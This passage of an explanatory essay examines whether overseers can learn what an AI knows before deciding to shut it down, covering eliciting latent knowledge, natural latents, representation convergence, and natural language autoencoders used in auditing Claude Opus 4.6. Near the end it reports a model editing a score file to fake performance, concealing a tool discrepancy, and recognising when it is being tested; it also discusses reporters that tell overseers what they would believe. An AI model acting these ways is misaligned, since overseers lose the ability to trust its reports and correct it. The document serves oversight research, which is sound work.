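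The researchers found a counterexample to every method, although they thought that penalizing computing time gave the direct translator a real advantage. Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that a solution exists for the worst case.

A translation is easier to find if its general form is known. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies the situation where the value of what an AI does is a weighted sum of features. The cases a human understands are then enough to work out the value of every other case, if the features of the other cases are weighted sums of theirs. Suppose an AI works overnight for a manager, and the features are the hours it saves and the files it damages. She values a night that saves three hours and damages nothing at +6, and a night that saves two hours and damages one file at −1. So each hour is worth 2 and each damaged file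 −5, and a night that saves three hours and damages 40 files is worth −194, though she has never judged one like it. If she had judged only nights without damage, she could not work out the value of a damaged file from them. The calculation also fails if 40 damaged files are more than 40 times as bad as one, or if the features leave out something she cares about.

### How could anyone check a translation?

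*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) proposes a formal test of whether an AI is interpretable to a person. The AI passes if, for every input, translating its conclusion into human terms gives the same result as translating the input and letting the person draw her own conclusion. Checking every input is impractical, since even 100 yes-or-no values have about $10^{30}$ combinations, and checking only a sample could miss an input where the results differ.

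Barbiero and colleagues prove that one can avoid testing every combination only if a smaller set of concepts carries the information the task needs and the translation of each concept is *sound*. In a sound translation, a sentence and its counterpart are true of the same objects, as with "red" and the Latin "rubrum". Soundness therefore requires more than a true description. For example, "on track" may be true of a night with corrupted backups, but it isn't a sound translation of "on track with corrupted backups" because it is also true of nights when the backups are fine.

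Agreement between the two routes doesn't rule out the human simulator, because the simulator always answers what a person would conclude from the video, so the routes agree automatically. Soundness does rule it out, because the simulator translates a state in which the diamond is gone as "the diamond is in the vault". But to check soundness in the cases that matter, someone has to know whether a hidden theft has taken place, which is what people wanted the reporter to tell them.

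The requirement that the concepts carry the necessary information is also too weak for shutdown decisions. Barbiero and colleagues measure this information in bits and require only that the concepts keep approximately all of it. A warning of a rare disaster carries so few bits that a set of concepts could omit the warning and still come very close to meeting the standard.

### Are clear questions enough?

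Christiano and colleagues consider only questions that already make sense to the human and have a clear answer for anyone who knows the facts. They call this *narrow* elicitation. They chose this restriction partly as a research strategy, since known training methods already fail on questions as plain as whether a diamond is in a room, and they also think there is a good chance that answers to such questions are enough to use powerful AI safely.

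They argue that people don't have to decide now what they want from the distant future. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to learn, their wiser future selves can answer the hard questions. If it ever becomes unclear whether someone is alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so an AI can reject any plan that leads there. The argument assumes that keeping people safe and reasonably happy is fairly easy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans.

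When a question has no clear answer, one can often ask about the past instead. If an AI assembles a strawberry from atoms, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but it clearly didn't grow on a strawberry plant. If a strawberry did grow on a plant, one can ask where the plant and its seed came from, and continue back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. In the same way, Christiano and colleagues want to know whether people look well on camera for the ordinary reasons. If the reasons are different, the reporter doesn't have to explain them. It could answer that something happened that humans wouldn't understand.

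This suits a shutdown decision well. The human can treat an unclear answer as a reason to stop, though she forgoes any gains from continuing. She can also ask about a danger's effects when she has no concept of its cause, as with the question about restoring the files, but she has to think to ask. Narrow elicitation also leaves out interference that makes no difference in human terms. If tiny machines in a man's brain led him to say "seven" when someone asked for a random number, Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation.

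### When the words stop fitting

A question that is clear today may become unclear when circumstances change. Stuart Armstrong calls this *model splintering*. His formalism defines a model by its features, the environments it covers and a probability distribution, in order to study the move from one imperfect model to another. When a model splinters, one situation in the coarse model corresponds to several in the finer one, and features that always occurred together may occur apart.

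Even the question of whether the manager can restore every file can have more than one answer. In her experience, opening, reading correctly and being the original have always gone together. Suppose the AI finds that the backups are damaged and reconstructs the lost documents from emails and drafts so well that nobody in the office notices a difference. She can then restore every file for daily work, but not for a court that needs an original contract. The answer depends on what she wants the files for, so knowing all the facts doesn't settle it.

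Some concepts may not match anything in the world. The pointers problem, as John Wentworth calls it, is the task of finding what a concept refers to. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he argues that human values depend on things people infer, such as the happiness of strangers, and that people want these things to be real, not just to look real. But people may be wrong about what exists. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, an AI that uses her model of the world will repeat her mistakes, while an AI with a better model may find nothing in it that corresponds to a ghost. Friedl and colleagues raise the same difficulty for honesty, since it isn't clear what an honest answer would be to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

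Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't solve the problem. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide. She ranks a world low only if she notices the mass graves, so the AI may learn that she objects to genocides that appear in the news. In that case, like the human simulator, it has learned what she would believe instead of what she cares about.

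A mistaken concept can still be partly useful. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. They would want the AI to say that miasma was present if ten guests fell ill after a party, because the word stands for whatever makes people fall ill together, but to say that it was absent if someone had poisoned the guests one by one. They set such cases aside as a matter for philosophy. Wentworth accepts that many concepts, such as "tree", refer to patterns that even an alien could recognize. Researchers later developed this idea into the theory of natural latents. The pointers problem therefore seems less serious for concepts like "diamond" or "backup" than for "consent".

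### Where would information about values come from?

The splintered question about the files leads to an argument against fully automatic ontology identification. Suppose people label a limited set of easy cases with plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. Suppose also that an automatic method produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

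The method can then build on its own results. One adds the new case to the easy set and trains again to get a reporter that can handle another. If no reporter ever gives a false "yes", all of them together never give one either, so the guarantee holds at every round. If the process can continue until no cases are left, it ends with the right answer to every case, including those like the reconstructed files, where the answer depends on what people want. But the labels contained only plain facts, so it is unclear where the information about values came from.

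The argument doesn't prove that the method is impossible. One reply is that repetition doesn't create information, so if the last reporter is right about the reconstructed files, the original labels and the method's assumptions must already have determined the answer. The argument depends on the premise that another case can always be added, which is harder to believe if some cases are disputed. If all the cases have clear answers, it may be possible to reach those answers without any information about values.

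The process might also continue forever without reaching a difficult case, for example if each round adds only nights whose log has one more blank line than before. No real reporter will be perfect, and if each round has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of 100 rounds without one is only 37%. Combining several reporters helps little if they tend to make the same mistakes.

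More practically, the reporter could stop extending a concept once it no longer clearly applies, but deciding when to stop may itself require knowledge of people's values. If a machine turned a diamond into its mirror image, molecule by molecule, the owner would lose nothing. A dog mirrored the same way might look healthy and then starve, because its body couldn't use ordinary food. A reporter that had learned "healthy" from normal dogs would have to treat mirroring as important for dogs, though not for diamonds.

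People learn each other's concepts from a few examples, and image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs. Neither is guaranteed to be right in every new case, but both favor some ways of extending a concept over others. If an AI shared people's assumptions about which extensions are natural, those assumptions could supply some of the information about values. The argument therefore seems to me to count against an automatic guarantee, but not against reporters that are often useful. A human can respond to "unclear" by stopping, so the main danger for a shutdown decision is a confident "yes" in a case like the mirrored dog.

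### What no translation can reveal

Even a perfect translator can report only what the AI itself represents. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes this limit in discussing informed oversight, in which the overseer tries to learn everything the AI knew when it produced an output. The overseer might, for example, ask the AI to describe a plan's main side effects. But the AI might design a new compound that turns out to be catastrophically destructive, like ice-nine, which freezes any water it touches in a Kurt Vonnegut novel. If the AI didn't foresee this, translating its internal state would not reveal the danger.

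In the terms used earlier, this is ignorance rather than omission. Each of the AI's states covers several finer states of the world, and here the same state covers both the harmless compound and the disastrous one. A translation can merge the AI's states but not divide them, so it can't distinguish the two compounds.

The AI may still know that nobody has tested the compound. "I know of no side effects" is then true, but the human can't tell from it whether the compound has passed many tests or had none. If the AI adds that there have been no tests, the human can stop the work until someone tests the compound.

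## If humans and AI systems share concepts, are those concepts enough?

Translation is easier when both sides already have the same concepts. John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* predicts that they often will. As the critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural* summarizes it, the world has compact descriptions that keep the information relevant to prediction, and a wide variety of minds should converge on them. Temperature is a typical example. Tracking one molecule in a room instead would help a mind predict almost nothing.

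People who find the hypothesis plausible hope that it also makes AI systems easier to direct. People mostly value things like friends, health and music, not the positions of atoms. If the things they value are natural abstractions, a capable AI will have learned them for its own purposes, and ontology identification will only require finding them inside the AI. A person could then decide about shutdown from a report in ordinary words, because the AI would share the concepts those words express.

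Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give some reasons to expect shared concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers also find structure inside neural networks that people can interpret. But these observations don't guarantee shared concepts, because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued, two models can make the same testable predictions and still have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask when one mind can be sure that its concept can be computed from another mind's concepts, whatever those are.

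### When does a concept translate?

Suppose a human and an AI each have a model of two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and their models make the same predictions about both. Each model explains the connection between the parts with a *latent variable*, a quantity that the model infers instead of observing directly. A latent variable is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the latent, learning about one part gives no further information about the other.
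- **Redundancy:** each part is enough, without the other, to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and two chunks that are far enough apart have almost nothing else in common. A complete list of the molecules in the first chunk also mediates, but it isn't redundant because it can't be determined from the second chunk.

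By the theorem, if the human's concept is natural, it is a function of any latent the AI might use to explain the connection between the same two parts. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, the human can work out her concept $H$ from either part, so $H=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent for a given value of the AI's latent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But these are always equal, so they can be independent only if neither varies, which means the AI's latent determines $H$.

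No weaker condition gives the same guarantee. The AI's latent could be all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$, since each mediates between the two parts. The human's concept must therefore be computable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If the AI's latent is also natural, each concept determines the other, so the human and the AI have the same concept under different labels.

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell use a coin example to show how the errors affect the result. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same for another 1,000 flips. She starts out thinking every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, and the majority side is nearly redundant because it is usually the same in both.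 Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

The theorem's bound is the mediation error, which is zero here, plus twice the redundancy error. Someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, and most of it comes from coins that are almost fair.

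### What does the guarantee cover in a shutdown decision?

The coin also shows that the guarantee holds in only one direction. The bias almost determines the majority side, but "mostly heads" could describe a coin that lands heads 51% of the time or one that always does. Suppose a bet on the next flip pays 1 for heads and costs 3 for tails, so it is worth taking only if the coin lands heads more than 75% of the time. A gambler who knows only "mostly heads" breaks even on average by taking the bet. If she knew the bias, she would take only the good bets and gain 0.25 on average.

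The theorem guarantees that a correct summary exists, but a cell can still contain both good and bad states. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains at least as much information. So the concept that is sure to translate is also the coarsest one that explains how the two parts are connected.

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss shutdown. The next two arguments apply their definitions to it and are not theirs.

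The redundancy condition excludes any fact that is present in only one place. Suppose an AI runs 1,000 machines and spreads the work so evenly that the overall load can be worked out from any 500 of them. Each machine also has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of running an unauthorised program. If the two parts are the two halves of the network, the overall load is very nearly a natural latent. An unauthorised program on machine 17 isn't part of that latent, because it can be detected only from the half that contains machine 17.

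There is about a 1% chance that at least one of the machines is running such a program. Suppose continuing is worth +1 if there is no such program and −1,000 if there is. Among the nights with a normal load, the gains come to 0.99 and the harms to 9.95. As with the corrupted backups, a manager who knows about the risk loses only the gains, while one who has never thought of it suffers all the harms. Both managers receive an accurate report that uses a concept they share with the AI. In the earlier examples, the deciding fact was also in one place, such as the version number of one office computer or the state of one set of backups.

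An approximate natural latent can leave out a danger even when that danger is present on every machine. Suppose a harmful update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching all 1,000 machines at once. Either half of the machines now reveals whether the update has arrived, so the update is as redundant as the load. A concept that covers both the load and the update is a natural latent with no extra error, but the load alone is almost as good. Once the load is known, the two halves share only whether the update has arrived, which carries just 0.011 bits of information, as the earlier one-in-a-thousand warning did.

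"Load" and "load and update" are therefore almost the same concept by the theorem's measure, although the manager can use only one of them to decide when to stop. An error of 0.12 bits, the bound in the coin example, is large enough to include all the uncertainty about an event with a probability of about 1.6%. If the event does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 16 units. The error in the coin example is harmless for most purposes because it occurs with nearly fair coins, where it matters little which side is in the majority. But a bound in bits is the same whether the uncertainty is about a nearly fair coin or a ruined archive.

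Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also assumes that the human and the AI make the same predictions about the two chosen parts, though they may disagree about everything else. The manager who had never heard of silent corruption expects to be able to restore her files after any on-track night, while the AI gives a one-in-thirteen chance that she can't. They disagree about the result of a restore test, so the theorem doesn't cover any pair of parts that includes it. Requiring agreement only about the chosen parts makes the assumption easier to meet. But it limits the guarantee to matters on which the human predicts as well as the AI, and many people use an AI because it predicts some things better than they do.

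### Can better concepts close the gap?

A defender of natural latents can reply that the two halves of the network were the wrong parts to compare. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents, and name those latents. For the unauthorised program, the two parts could be machine 17 now and machine 17 an hour later. If the program keeps running while most of the machine's memory changes, it can be detected from the machine's state at either time.

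They describe a general version of this for systems that change step by step. If a system keeps some component of its state after enough steps and effectively loses the rest, that component is approximately a natural latent between the starting and final states. Many dangers persist this way. Corrupted backups stay corrupted, for instance, so "corrupted" can be a natural concept even if only one disk is affected.

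I think this reply shows that humans and AI systems can share concepts for local dangers, but it leaves open who decides where to apply them. Each of the 1,000 machines has its own files, accounts and connections, and a report on the persistent features of all of them would be too long to be a summary. To shorten it, the AI has to know which features matter to the manager. Brief events are even harder to report, because a command that runs once and then erases its record may leave nothing to find later.

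The human could also add a concept to the report, such as whether any machine is running an unauthorised program, alongside the overall load. This takes one extra yes-or-no answer and, by Blackwell's theorem, can't worsen her decisions. But the designer has to think of the danger first. The theorem can help show that a proposed concept will translate, but not which concept to propose.

A third reply is that human values concern large-scale features of the world. People object to a rogue program because it loses files or harms customers, and effects that spread widely can be detected in many places. This is plausible, and the effects may not have to spread very far. Once the program is on ten randomly chosen machines, the chance that a given half of the network contains none of them is only about one in a thousand. So if the danger grows slowly, the manager may get enough warning from a concept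 based on the whole network, but the warning comes too late if the program can delete the archive as soon as it reaches the first machine.

The theory also faces objections unrelated to shutdown. Whether a natural latent exists can depend on how someone divides the system into variables. Suppose two machines share a workload that is either heavy or light, and each machine's load varies around the shared level with independent, bell-shaped noise of the same size. Each load gives evidence about whether the workload is heavy. But the sum and difference of the two loads describe the pair equally well. The shared workload cancels out of the difference, which is independent of the sum. These new variables have nothing in common for a natural latent to capture, although together they contain exactly the same information as the original loads.

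Defenders answer that, in physics, things mostly affect their immediate surroundings, so splitting the world by place and time is less arbitrary than splitting it into sums and differences. That seems right for many everyday objects. But physicists often describe two bodies by their centre of mass and the distance between them, so locality doesn't rule out every alternative.

Another objection is that the human's concept may be too difficult to compute from the AI's latent, even though the theorem shows that the latent determines it. An encrypted message can completely determine the original text and still be practically impossible to decrypt. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge part of this difficulty by saying that agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents. Their guarantee therefore does not provide the honest reporter that Christiano and colleagues were looking for.

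Finally, the theorem applies if a concept is natural, but it doesn't establish whether real minds learn natural concepts. Wentworth and Lorell expect that they often do. A system with limited capacity benefits from storing the smallest variable that connects what it sees with what it must predict. A system that must cope with faulty inputs benefits from tracking whatever many inputs reveal. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens in practice.

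### Do separately trained models converge?

The best-known evidence comes from comparing neural networks. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *representation*. The numbers in two networks have no common meaning, so researchers usually compare which inputs each network places close together. In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported that more capable networks agreed more about which inputs belong close together, even when one network was trained on images and the other on text. They proposed that networks with different training converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, and called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*.

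Their main measure was *neighbour overlap*, calculated on 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, it compares the ten nearest images according to an image model with the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counts how many of the ten belong to the same pairs. A score of 1 means the lists always match. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Several studies from 2026 dispute what such scores show. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more similar by chance. Wider models represent each input with more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even between unrelated representations. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a high score by chance becomes more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger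 and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. With *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the inputs, the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are. They regard this as refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it.

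But ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs is a coarse test. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million images and captions. With so many candidates, an image model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the photograph's caption with one about the same model of car.

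| Neighbours compared | Image model and language model | Two models of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 1,024 | 0.135 | not part of this comparison |
| 10 out of 15 million | 0.008 | still strong |
| Nearest 1% at each size | stable | not part of this comparison |

Scores for pairs of the same kind ranged from 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the collapse in scores between images and text. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, recent models no longer follow the upward trend Huh and colleagues reported.

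Koepke and colleagues also tested models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories. Agreement between image and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between image models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broad layout, but only 51–58% when they compared the full ordering of distances. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words. The researchers conclude that the models share coarse categories but organize the details differently. However, agreement on the ordering within a single category reached 77–85%, which fits this conclusion less neatly.

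*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed both the scale and the type of measure at once, because they compared the identity of near neighbours with distances across the whole collection. The paper therefore adds a measure based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. Agreement on which inputs were linked grew with capability, as neighbour overlap had, but it weakened when the lengths of the links also had to agree. The paper concludes that models converge on relationships across the whole collection, and much less on distances.

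Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, respond that about 88% of the shared links in these trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. They also question the correction by Gröger and colleagues, which turned an upward trend of 0.68 in CKA into a downward one of −0.85 for one family of language models, LLaMA-1. They could predict this drop from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of picking the best match, the trend kept its direction. They consider convergence on the overall structure an open question.

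They attribute the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to scale. An input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so the test becomes finer as the collection grows. Koepke and colleagues agree, but argue that models with the same representation should pass the test at every scale. The finer test is more relevant to a shutdown decision, because two models might both classify a sound backup and a corrupted one as backups and still disagree about which other cases the corrupted one resembles.

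Shi and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by ordering the measures by strength. One measure is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Two models that agree exactly on all distances also agree on every list of neighbours, but models with the same lists of neighbours can differ on distances. This ordering resembles Blackwell's ordering of summaries.

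Researchers disagree about how much the measurements establish. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent alignment may come from accidental correlations, and suggests studying what representations do in a task. That approach would suit the shutdown question better, because average similarity gives rare cases almost no weight. If two models shared all their neighbours for 1,023 of 1,024 inputs and none for the last, their average neighbour overlap would still be 0.999.

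Most of these studies compare AI systems with other AI systems, so even perfect convergence wouldn't show that people have the same concepts. Chess programs, for example, have concepts that expert players had to learn from them. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a more direct test, which is whether a model's size and competence predict how closely it matches brain activity. They should if larger and more competent models approach an ideal representation that human brains share. A positive result still wouldn't show that a person and an AI both have the distinction a particular decision requires.

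Researchers have also studied convergence mainly in models of images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that it remains largely unexplored in models that predict how actions change the state of the world. A manager deciding whether to shut down an AI needs that kind of prediction, because she has to know what will happen if she lets it continue.

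## How much do today's verbal summaries of a model's internal state leave out?

A manager bases her decision on a description in words, which a similarity score between two networks doesn't provide. Researchers now have tools that translate a language model's internal state directly into words, without asking the model to describe its own work. These tools are early attempts at the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined, so researchers can use them to start measuring what such a reporter omits.

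A language model reads and writes text in pieces called *tokens*, usually words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of its network produces an *activation*, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far. One activation is a small part of the fine-grained state, and people can't read it.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that the AI company Anthropic has used on its Claude models. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models, both built from copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for coming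 close to the original. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{E\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average of all activations. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation as input, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would attend to in each text. The score was about 0.3–0.4 after this initial training and rose to 0.6–0.8 with further training. By this measure, the explanations leave out 20–40% of the variance.

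That percentage is of little use for judging a shutdown decision, because variance, like entropy, doesn't depend on payoffs. If a danger arises in one case in a thousand and shifts the activation by a distance whose square equals the total variance, an NLA could omit it every time and still score 0.999. The missing 20–40% could also be information a manager doesn't need, such as how the model keeps track of punctuation.

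The part the NLA recovers is also hard to interpret. The reconstructor contains the same early and middle layers as the model under study, so it can repeat much of the model's computation if it receives the text the model was reading. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a reconstructor that received the last 64 tokens of the text scored 0.81. But quoting the text doesn't show what the model concluded from it. The NLAs for Claude sometimes quote their input, though their explanations are too short to copy all of it.

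### Informative themes, invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations were informative using five tests in which they knew roughly what an activation should contain. Scores improved during training for three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. This NLA had the lowest reconstruction score of the three but did best on four of the five tests, so a better reconstruction score doesn't reliably indicate a more informative explanation. The researchers also note that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that an NLA adds anything to the transcript.

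The explanations often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The researchers had another model extract claims from the explanations and check them against the text. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and the researchers advise reading the explanations for themes and repeated points.

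This is good advice for someone who wants ideas about why a model behaves oddly. It is less helpful for a shutdown decision that depends on a detail, such as the version number in the clean-up script. An explanation could be right that the AI is checking backups but wrong about whether they are sound.

### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. The text may still describe that activation wrongly. Suppose a verbalizer writes "the backups are blue" whenever they are corrupted. A reconstructor that has learned this pattern can recover the state perfectly, but a manager who takes the words literally learns nothing about the corruption, because she doesn't know which states produce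 that message.

In the summer of 2026, researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one from ordinary summaries and one from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the NLAs' explanations into claims and scored each one from 0 to 1 for how true it was of the text. The researchers call this score *plausibility*, because a claim can be true of the text without being true of the model's computation.

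| Summaries used for the warm start | Plausibility after the warm start | Plausibility after full training | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

Training for reconstruction made the ordinary NLA's summaries less plausible. The other NLA rebuilt activations almost as well, even though nearly everything it wrote was false. One likely reason is that it still usually quoted the last token correctly, which helps the reconstructor more than anything else in a summary. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token scored 0.67.

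Training did remove some useless material. When every starting summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared after about an eighth of the training. The experiment also used one small, rather old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, although its FVE was only 0.61. So the result doesn't show that larger NLAs are equally unreliable, but it does show that a reconstruction score can't rule this out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had themselves warned that the training objective doesn't require an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

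*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. The test used the reconstructor to turn each candidate description back into an activation, then scored the description by how close the result came to the real activation. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When it was compared with copies of itself that had one claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", it scored higher in only 60.2% of comparisons over 35 conversations. Chance would give 50%, and the standard error is 6.7 points, so this result is only about one and a half standard errors above chance.

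Since the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and could see the real activation, Denamganaï treats the reconstructor's score as an upper limit on how well a human reader could do. But the test may be too harsh. It assumes the verbalizer's original explanation was true, and NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B make many false claims. If the claim he changed was already false, the choice was between two false descriptions, with no reason to prefer the original.

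Under Denamganaï's definition, what a monitor reads settles a claim if the claim is true of every computation that would have produced the same reading. Those computations make up a cell in the earlier account. Reading the activations as well as the transcript can therefore help only with claims that the transcript doesn't settle. All the claims in his test were about the conversation, so the test doesn't measure how well an NLA reveals what a model plans to do next, which matters more for shutdown.

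There is some evidence that verbal summaries can reveal hidden information. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They applied an NLA to the difference between each altered model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the altered models. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) addresses false details by judging each claim separately. It also compares the score from the verbalizer's partner reconstructor with the score from an independent one.

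### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces the internal features that contribute to an answer, supported the account of where 491 came from.

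In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The explanations mentioned the other language long before the model used it, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The audit also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested. This matters when someone lets an AI keep running because it behaved well in a test, since it may behave differently when it believes the situation is real. The researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as "aware" if any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic's *Natural Language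 Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use of Claude by people who had agreed to share their data.

Nobody can check these rates against what the model believed, so the researchers could check only whether the rates moved in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven. They warn against reading 20% as the model's own probability that it is in a test. In an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA found awareness less often than the model's own words revealed it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long.

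An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of text. The researchers regard this length as roughly the practical limit. A manager would need someone to summarize the explanations, and that second summary could leave out the one that mattered.

### What a model is ready to say

An NLA may write about things that the model under study could not report itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, instead examines which parts of an activation the model is ready to put into words. For each token in the model's vocabulary, a method called the *Jacobian lens* estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the chance that the model says that token, now or later. Averaging this effect over 1,000 texts gives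 one direction in activation space per token. The *J-space* consists of activations formed by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

The researchers split each activation into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. For the representation of a single concept, such as a sport or a country, its median share was 6–7%.

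The researchers then tested what each part does by exchanging one concept for another. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category and then named it. In another, it had to work out an unstated step. For example, to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it must first identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

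| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the model's five likeliest answers | Model's conclusion changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. More than 90% of the variance lies outside the J-space, but it includes most of the representation of concepts the model can report, and the small part inside the J-space has most of the effect on what the model says and concludes. So we can't conclude from the variance that the model is unable to report 90% of what it knows.

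The J-space can lack a fact that the model is using. In one experiment, the model continued a passage of fixed-width lines and broke its own lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Altering the J-space's representations of numbers had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the number did appear, and altering it changed the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing the J-space's most active contents reduced the model's multi-step reasoning to almost nothing, but the model still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before.

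If a model handled a danger in the same automatic way, a person reading its J-space might see no sign of the danger until she thought to ask about it. The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts, so it has no single direction for "silent corruption".

Even a one-word reading may contain enough for a supervisor to decide to stop a run and check the model's work. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the J-space while the model typed the false numbers.

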